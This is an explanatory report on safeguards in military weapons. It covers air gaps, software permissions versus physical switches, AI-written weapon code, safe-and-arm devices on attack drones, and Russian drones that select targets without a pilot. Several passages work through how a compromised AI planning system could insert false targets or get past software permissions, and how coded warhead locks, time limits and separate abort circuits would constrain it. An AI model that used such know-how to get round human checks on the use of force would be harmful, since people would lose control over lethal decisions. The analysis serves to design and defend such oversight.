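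Designers can still choose how much to separate a weapon from outside networks, as two of the Navy's anti-ship weapons show. The Over-the-Horizon Weapon System is a standalone system with its own operator console and needs little integration with its host ship, according to DOT&E. The Navy is developing a version of its air-launched LRASM missile that can communicate beyond the line of sight. Such a link could let a crew correct the missile's course when the target ship moves, but it could also carry a false correction after the aircrew has finished its checks.

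### Laptops, updates and suppliers

Even if a force cuts every network link, technicians still connect equipment to weapons to read fault codes and load data. If one maintenance laptop serves 20 aircraft and picks up malicious software, all 20 are exposed, even if no network connects them.

In 2011 malicious software infected computers that supported American drone operations. The Air Force said it had found the software on portable drives approved for moving data between systems. It also said that the infected computers were separate from the controls pilots used to fly the drones, and that the pilots never lost control. The approved drives let the software into the support computers, but the separation between those computers and the flight controls apparently held.

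Software updates present a harder choice, because installing a security fix untested could break a missile or an aircraft, while waiting leaves a known weakness open. Officials in one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular places, which reduces the number of connections but lengthens the wait. In its latest annual report, DOT&E recommended testing the security of "software factories", the shared tools and teams that produce code for military systems, because a corrupted factory could send the same fault to many weapons through their normal updates.

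AI now writes some of that code. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve any AI change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result and must record which models and versions they used. That record could be useful if a force used the same AI model to plan strikes and to write weapon software, since a flaw in the model could then appear on both sides of the air gap. Human approval helps only if reviewers have time to understand the code, and AI can produce code much faster than people can read it.

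Suppliers can introduce a weakness before the weapon reaches its owner. Borja cites a 2018 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which found that officials had not followed some rules against supply-chain sabotage in three Air Force programmes, including those for the satellites that detect missile launches and the terminals that carry nuclear orders. Suppliers can also introduce weaknesses by mistake. Spectre, a weakness disclosed in 2018, came from the way almost all modern processors worked, so buyers could not simply replace their chips.

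### A software permission and a switch

Planning software often has permissions that limit what it can do, such as a setting that lets it draft a fire order but not send one. The setting is stored on a computer, where an administrator can change it. So can an intruder who obtains an administrator's rights, as the Pentagon's own test teams did in several of the systems that GAO reviewed. The computer that enforces the permission may also be the one under attack.

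If a hand-operated switch sits in the firing circuit and has no data connection or motor that lets a computer move it, only a person at the weapon can change its position. The manual safety switch in a Minuteman silo is of this type. So is a pilot's release button, provided that it closes the weapon's circuit directly instead of signaling a computer to do so.

A switch is also far easier to check than software. An inspector can trace the wires and test both positions in minutes. A program with 40 yes-or-no settings has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 35 years. Careful analysis can replace testing every combination, but the inspector must then trust the analysis and repeat it after each update.

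Permissions have advantages over a switch. An administrator can give different people different powers, withdraw them remotely and keep a record of every use. A switch works for anyone who reaches it, including a thief, and someone may leave it in the wrong position. It also does not protect against a false order that the person at the weapon believes.

A force could use both a software permission to control who may send an order and a physical switch to ensure that nothing fires until somebody at the weapon allows it. A one-way link could report the switch's position to headquarters without giving any computer a way to change it. Upgrades are the main threat to this arrangement. For example, adding a motor so that crews can operate the switch from a safe distance would turn it into another software permission.

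## Armed drones and weapons that select their own targets

Small attack drones have fewer safeguards than bombs or missiles. A soldier fits the warhead, a safety device keeps it from exploding early, and a pilot watches the camera and commands the attack. Jamming the radio cuts the pilot off from the drone. Armed forces have responded by letting software on the drone finish the attack, and Russia has begun launching drones that carry no radio.

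### Two small weapons and their barriers

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. II MEF, a large Marine Corps formation, described a test in which a staff sergeant attached a charge of explosive and steel balls to the underside of a Neros Archer drone. The charge included an electronic safe-and-arm device, which does the job of a fuze's safety features. The sergeant flew the drone to within striking distance of the target before sending the final command. During the tests, a munition that Marines dropped from another drone went off slightly early, while it was still falling.

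Fitting the warhead is the hardest step for software to perform, and it can also bring in a second person. DefenseScoop reports that one group of Marines certified 14 drone operators and, separately, 11 payload specialists who arm the drones. This division of labour falls well short of a two-person rule because it does not require the specialist to know the target. Military Times (2026) reports that soldiers in South Korea fitted C4 explosive to the same type of drone in August 2026, which was their division's first use of live ordnance with it.

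A safe-and-arm device can detect launch less easily on a drone than on a missile. A missile's fuze can sense the push of the rocket motor, but a quadcopter lifts off gently, and its motion may look much like that of a box in the back of a truck. The device therefore has to rely more on commands, which software can send. *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* (DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal, 2025) reported in July 2025 that US Army engineers were still developing a device for drone munitions that met the fuze standard. *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* (Barth, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Army was testing one called HEX, which recognises the attached warhead, arms in a fixed sequence and gives the operator guidance through the goggles.

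HEX belongs to a family of parts with a common interface, which the Army planned to move out of development in 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration*. The interface covers both the mechanical fit and the safety-critical connection between the ground station and the warhead. One well-tested design is better than dozens of improvised ones, though a flaw in it would be present in every drone that used it.

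A loitering munition, which circles until its operator finds a target, usually leaves the factory with its warhead installed, so nobody at the launch site handles the explosive separately. One person can carry the American Switchblade 400, which weighs 40 pounds with its launch tube, and have it ready in five minutes, according to The War Zone's *Tank-Busting Switchblade 400 Joins AeroVironment's Family Of Kamikaze Drones*. The manufacturer relies on other barriers, and its 2020 announcement, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, describes an arming sequence that requires a person, as well as a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator cancel an attack.

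Small drones are moving the same way. In November 2026 a company called Vector introduced a drone, safe-and-arm device and controller as one set (Terrill, 2026, *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*). The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme has named five suppliers of "preferred munitions" after reviewing payloads from 17 companies (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*). The founder of one of those suppliers said that without a warhead an attack drone is "just a flying object", which is also a good reason to put any lock in the warhead.

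### What remains when the link fails

The table compares three situations. In the second, the pilot locks the drone onto a target before jamming cuts the link, and the drone's software continues the attack.

| Barrier | Working link | Link lost after lock-on | No radio on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead fitted by hand | Before launch | Before launch | Before launch |
| Safe-and-arm device | Can require a command from the pilot | Holds only if the pilot had not yet armed it | Must rely on a timer or the drone's own sensors |
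| Launch | A person | A person | A person |
| Choice of target | The pilot | The pilot, before the link failed | Software, within an area or target type that a person set |
| Attack command | The pilot | The pilot, by locking on | None after launch |
| Cancelling | The pilot, until the last moments | Nobody | Nobody |

Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft, shows how common it has become for drones to complete an attack on their own after an operator selects the target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that every mass-produced version can do this. The operator locks on to a moving object that stands out from its background, and the onboard computer follows it without identifying whether it is, for example, a tank or a tractor. The first model reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the more sophisticated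 Lancet. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

The pilot decides to strike based on what the camera shows at lock-on. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to fly the last two kilometres, long enough for someone to walk up to the target. Artillery crews accept a similar risk because they can't recall a shell either, but a shell falls near the point they aimed at, while homing software can switch to a different object. In January 2024, footage showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

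Forces under heavy jamming consider this trade-off worthwhile. The head of Ukraine's military AI centre told the Associated Press in *The AP Interview* that AI was "about our survival", and many newer systems shift to autonomous functions when the enemy jams them. According to Army Recognition, the Switchblade 400 has onboard software that helps to classify targets under jamming, but it keeps the operator's authorisation and the wave-off. Neither can work once the link has failed completely. If the munition then continues, the operator cannot cancel the strike, and if it breaks off, the jamming has stopped the attack.

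### Older weapons that fire without individual approval

Navies and armies have long used weapons that attack without anyone approving each shot. Contact mines are the simplest. A 1907 treaty limited where and when they could explode by requiring unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose.

Anti-personnel landmines often had no built-in time limit and could not distinguish a soldier from a child, which is largely why more than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning them. In 2025 five NATO members near Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, a separate 1996 protocol requires that no more than one in ten fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and that a backup leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days.

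Ship defence guns work under tighter limits. The American Phalanx has its own radar and, in automatic mode, fires at fast objects approaching the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Sailors instead decide when to switch on automatic mode, and they can order the gun to hold fire. The gun stays on the ship, has a short range and ignores most things a crew would not want to hit.

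Accidents have still happened. In 1991 an American frigate's Phalanx fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips, and several rounds hit the battleship USS Missouri, which had released the strips. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The Patriot battery that fired automatically at an American F/A-18 in 2003 had a much longer range than a Phalanx and was operating among many friendly aircraft, so the type of target it was set to attack was too broad for where it was used.

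Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, has even fewer limits. It flies over an area and attacks radar transmitters without further approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Harpy already met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy's main safeguard is its narrow target type, since cars and houses do not emit air defence radar signals.

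A drone that uses a camera to search for vehicles or people may select civilian ones. It can also travel, and without a radio link nobody can stop it before its battery or fuel runs out. That limit is weaker for the "sleeping drones" described in Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, which both sides in Ukraine leave on the ground for hours until a target appears. Such a drone is an ambush weapon if a pilot is watching through its camera, but closer to a flying mine if software chooses the target.

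### The evidence on V2U

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was using a drone called V2U on the Sumy front that could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries up to three kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres. A small Nvidia computer compares the camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, so the drone does not depend on satellite navigation. The computer also runs YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition program.

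A drone's ability to select targets does not prove that it used that ability. UNITED24 Media reported that early V2Us could also be flown by hand over a Ukrainian mobile phone network. CSIS found that drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. The missing hardware is the best evidence of autonomy, because an operator cannot steer a drone that has no way to receive a signal.

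In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. CSIS treats the attack as autonomous, but it is weaker evidence because V2Us still carried modems at the time, so an operator may have intervened. CSIS also suggests, as an inference, that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings.

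Another attack came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. The wreckage had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so Ukrainian experts could read it, and they found stored terrain images and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

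All of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have a motive to stress the danger, although reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones. It is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but how much the software chose is less certain. The experts believe that an operator sends a drone towards a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks an object there, such as a propane tank. If so, the software chose only the aim point within a site that a person had selected, so a person made more of the decision than if the drone had searched a city freely.

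The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths of their kind. CSIS had already written that Russia kept developing V2U despite civilian casualties, so whether these were the first depends on how much autonomy a drone must have to count. Before the July strike, more than a dozen people interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said that no weapon yet did everything from navigation to attack without a pilot. The later drones without antennas make that claim hard to defend.

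Russia is developing other models, including Shahed long-range drones with AI modules and the Geran-4, which Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says can find and strike targets by itself. The Nvidia computers cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell them in Russia, but resale markets supply them, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Ukraine is also testing target-selecting AI in Russian-occupied Crimea and has reported no deaths from the tests. It has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

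El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without people, while some experts argue that they are safer. The safety argument has some force when the alternative is artillery, since a drone that recognises its target could avoid attacking anything else. But this depends on what its users have taught it to recognise as a target, which at Zaporizhzhia apparently included objects found at a petrol station.

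### A new command and faster approvals

The United States has reorganised its drone programmes around speed and numbers. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo of 30 November says the Pentagon will nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

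According to the memo, the command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win the contest over cost. The published mission statement does not mention control over the use of force. A single command could still improve control by requiring one safe-and-arm standard and one set of release rules, where the services now have several. Its planners have until the end of December to discuss its buying powers with Congress, which would be a good time to settle such requirements.

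Just Security found no reports that American forces had fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though projects in development, including one for armed autonomous jet skis, could produce one. Suppliers have also had some influence, but a supplier's refusal is effective only until the buyer finds another supplier. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth responded by ordering officials to label the company a supply-chain risk, and signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI on the Pentagon's terms.

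Approval of weapons that shoot down drones is also getting faster. In a 5 November memo, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Legal reviews continue. In October the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons, which use beams such as lasers or microwaves, as the first of their kind for use and testing against drones at bases in the United States (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

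Like a ship's gun, a weapon that defends a base against drones has a fixed place, a short range and a target that is normally a machine. The case for speed is therefore stronger than it is for attack drones. But the reporting rule requires an officer who refuses a request to explain the refusal, and Vincent's account mentions no matching record for approvals that go wrong. An American base may also have civilian aircraft nearby, which a ship at sea can more easily avoid.

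### One consent for hundreds of drones

If each drone has its own pilot, 500 drones need 500 people to look at 500 targets, but one person can launch 500 drones that navigate themselves. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years.

Suppose one officer releases 500 drones against a list of 500 targets, and a compromised planner has put five false ones on the list. The officer has time to check ten at random against independent images. Even if every check is perfect, the officer has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a false target. A 95 percent chance would require checking 225 targets, which would take almost four hours at a minute each.

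Pilots would do better because they would look at every target at the time of attack, which a check before launch cannot do. But if each pilot who saw a false target on camera had an even chance of recognising the mistake, two or three of the five attacks would still go ahead.

A flaw in the drones' recognition software would also affect all of them, because every drone carries the same copy. If the software mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one in one attack out of 100 (an invented rate), a force that launched 2,200 drones in a month would make about 22 such mistakes. Someone who altered the software before technicians copied it could make these mistakes far more frequent without changing the target list.

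The delay between spotting a target and attacking it adds to the problem. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and Pentagon rules do not make clear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, so letting the swarm hunt them would turn approval to attack one formation into permission to search an area the size of a city.

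### Codes for warheads

*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that building human control into weapons will do more than defining it in policy. Much of the control in American drones rests on settings and procedures. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Just Security concludes that a weapon becomes autonomous partly because its users choose to let it act alone. A hardware lock would make a choice to keep human control harder to reverse by accident or through software.

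The nearest equivalent to a permissive action link would be a small coded lock in each drone's safe-and-arm device. If the codes stayed off every network, a compromised planner could fly the drones but could not arm their warheads.

The parts would be cheap. Suppose a lock costs $30 and wrongly stays shut on one drone in 50. Over 2,200 launches of a $300 drone, the locks would cost $66,000 and the 44 wasted drones about $13,000, which together is less than the price of two Lancets. The greater burden would fall on soldiers, who must enter codes in a trench, in the dark, while enemy drones search for them. The old objection to permissive action links, that the code might not arrive, is stronger for an infantry squad than for an air base.

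Codes would also help against capture, since an enemy who took a crate of warheads could not use them without the codes. But each warhead would need its own code, or one captured drone could reveal the code for all of them. The unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia shows how much information careless design can reveal.

No armed force appears to have announced such locks for small drones. They might be most useful for large salvos. If one code enabled at most 20 warheads, releasing 500 drones would require 25 codes, and commanders could give the codes to different people with different sources of information. If a corrupted target list fooled one of those people, it would affect 20 drones instead of 500.

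### Limits on place and time

A safe-and-arm device could also prevent a weapon from arming outside a set area or after a set time. Many drones already carry a satellite receiver and a clock, so the extra parts would cost little. As a related safeguard, the US Army's Excalibur artillery shell is designed to stay unarmed if its guidance fails. The Chinese manufacturer DJI long used software to block its civilian drones from flying near airports, but in January 2025 it replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

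The main objection to limits on where a weapon can arm is that they are unreliable. Jamming disrupts satellite signals where drones are most useful, and a false signal could make a drone misjudge its position. If the device blocks arming when the drone's position is uncertain, an enemy can disable a whole salvo with a jammer, but if it allows arming, the limit has no effect. Matching the camera's view to stored images avoids the jamming, but the images probably come from the same planning software as the targets, so they may not be an independent check. A time limit is more reliable because a clock needs no outside signal.

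Neither limit would stop a compromised planner that also set them. The person launching the drone would have to enter them directly into the safe-and-arm device, using an order that did not come through the planning software. Even a crude setting, such as a maximum flight time on a dial, would have stopped a drone from hunting scattered tanks for an hour.

Expiry is the simplest time limit on a weapon. Scatterable mines have used it for decades, and a Switchblade that finds no target can be destroyed in flight before its battery runs out, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. If the warhead explodes when it expires, it leaves nothing for an enemy to study, but it may come down on a village. If it instead drains its firing circuit and goes inert, it is safer for people nearby but easier for the enemy to take apart. Ukrainian investigators learned as much as they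 did about Russian drones partly because some failed to explode and survived largely intact.

### A separate way to abort

The wave-off on Switchblade shows that soldiers will accept an abort command, but a command that passes through the flight computer fails if that computer is compromised. A hardware abort would use its own receiver, wired to the safe-and-arm device, like the receivers on missiles in test flights. The receiver and its battery would add weight, which matters on an aircraft that carries a few kilograms.

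Jamming would block the abort signal along with the drone's other radio signals. If the warhead disarmed whenever the abort receiver lost contact, the drone would again be vulnerable to jamming, the weakness that led Russia and Ukraine to add autonomy. If the whole fleet shared one abort code, an enemy who extracted it from a captured receiver could broadcast the abort and ground every drone at once, so each drone would need its own code.

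Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which avoid radio jamming. Arab News reports that these drones can reach up to 30 kilometres. The cable could carry an abort signal to a separate circuit as well as the pilot's commands. However, its weight reduces the drone's range and explosive load, and in a salvo of 500 drones, someone would need to monitor each cable.
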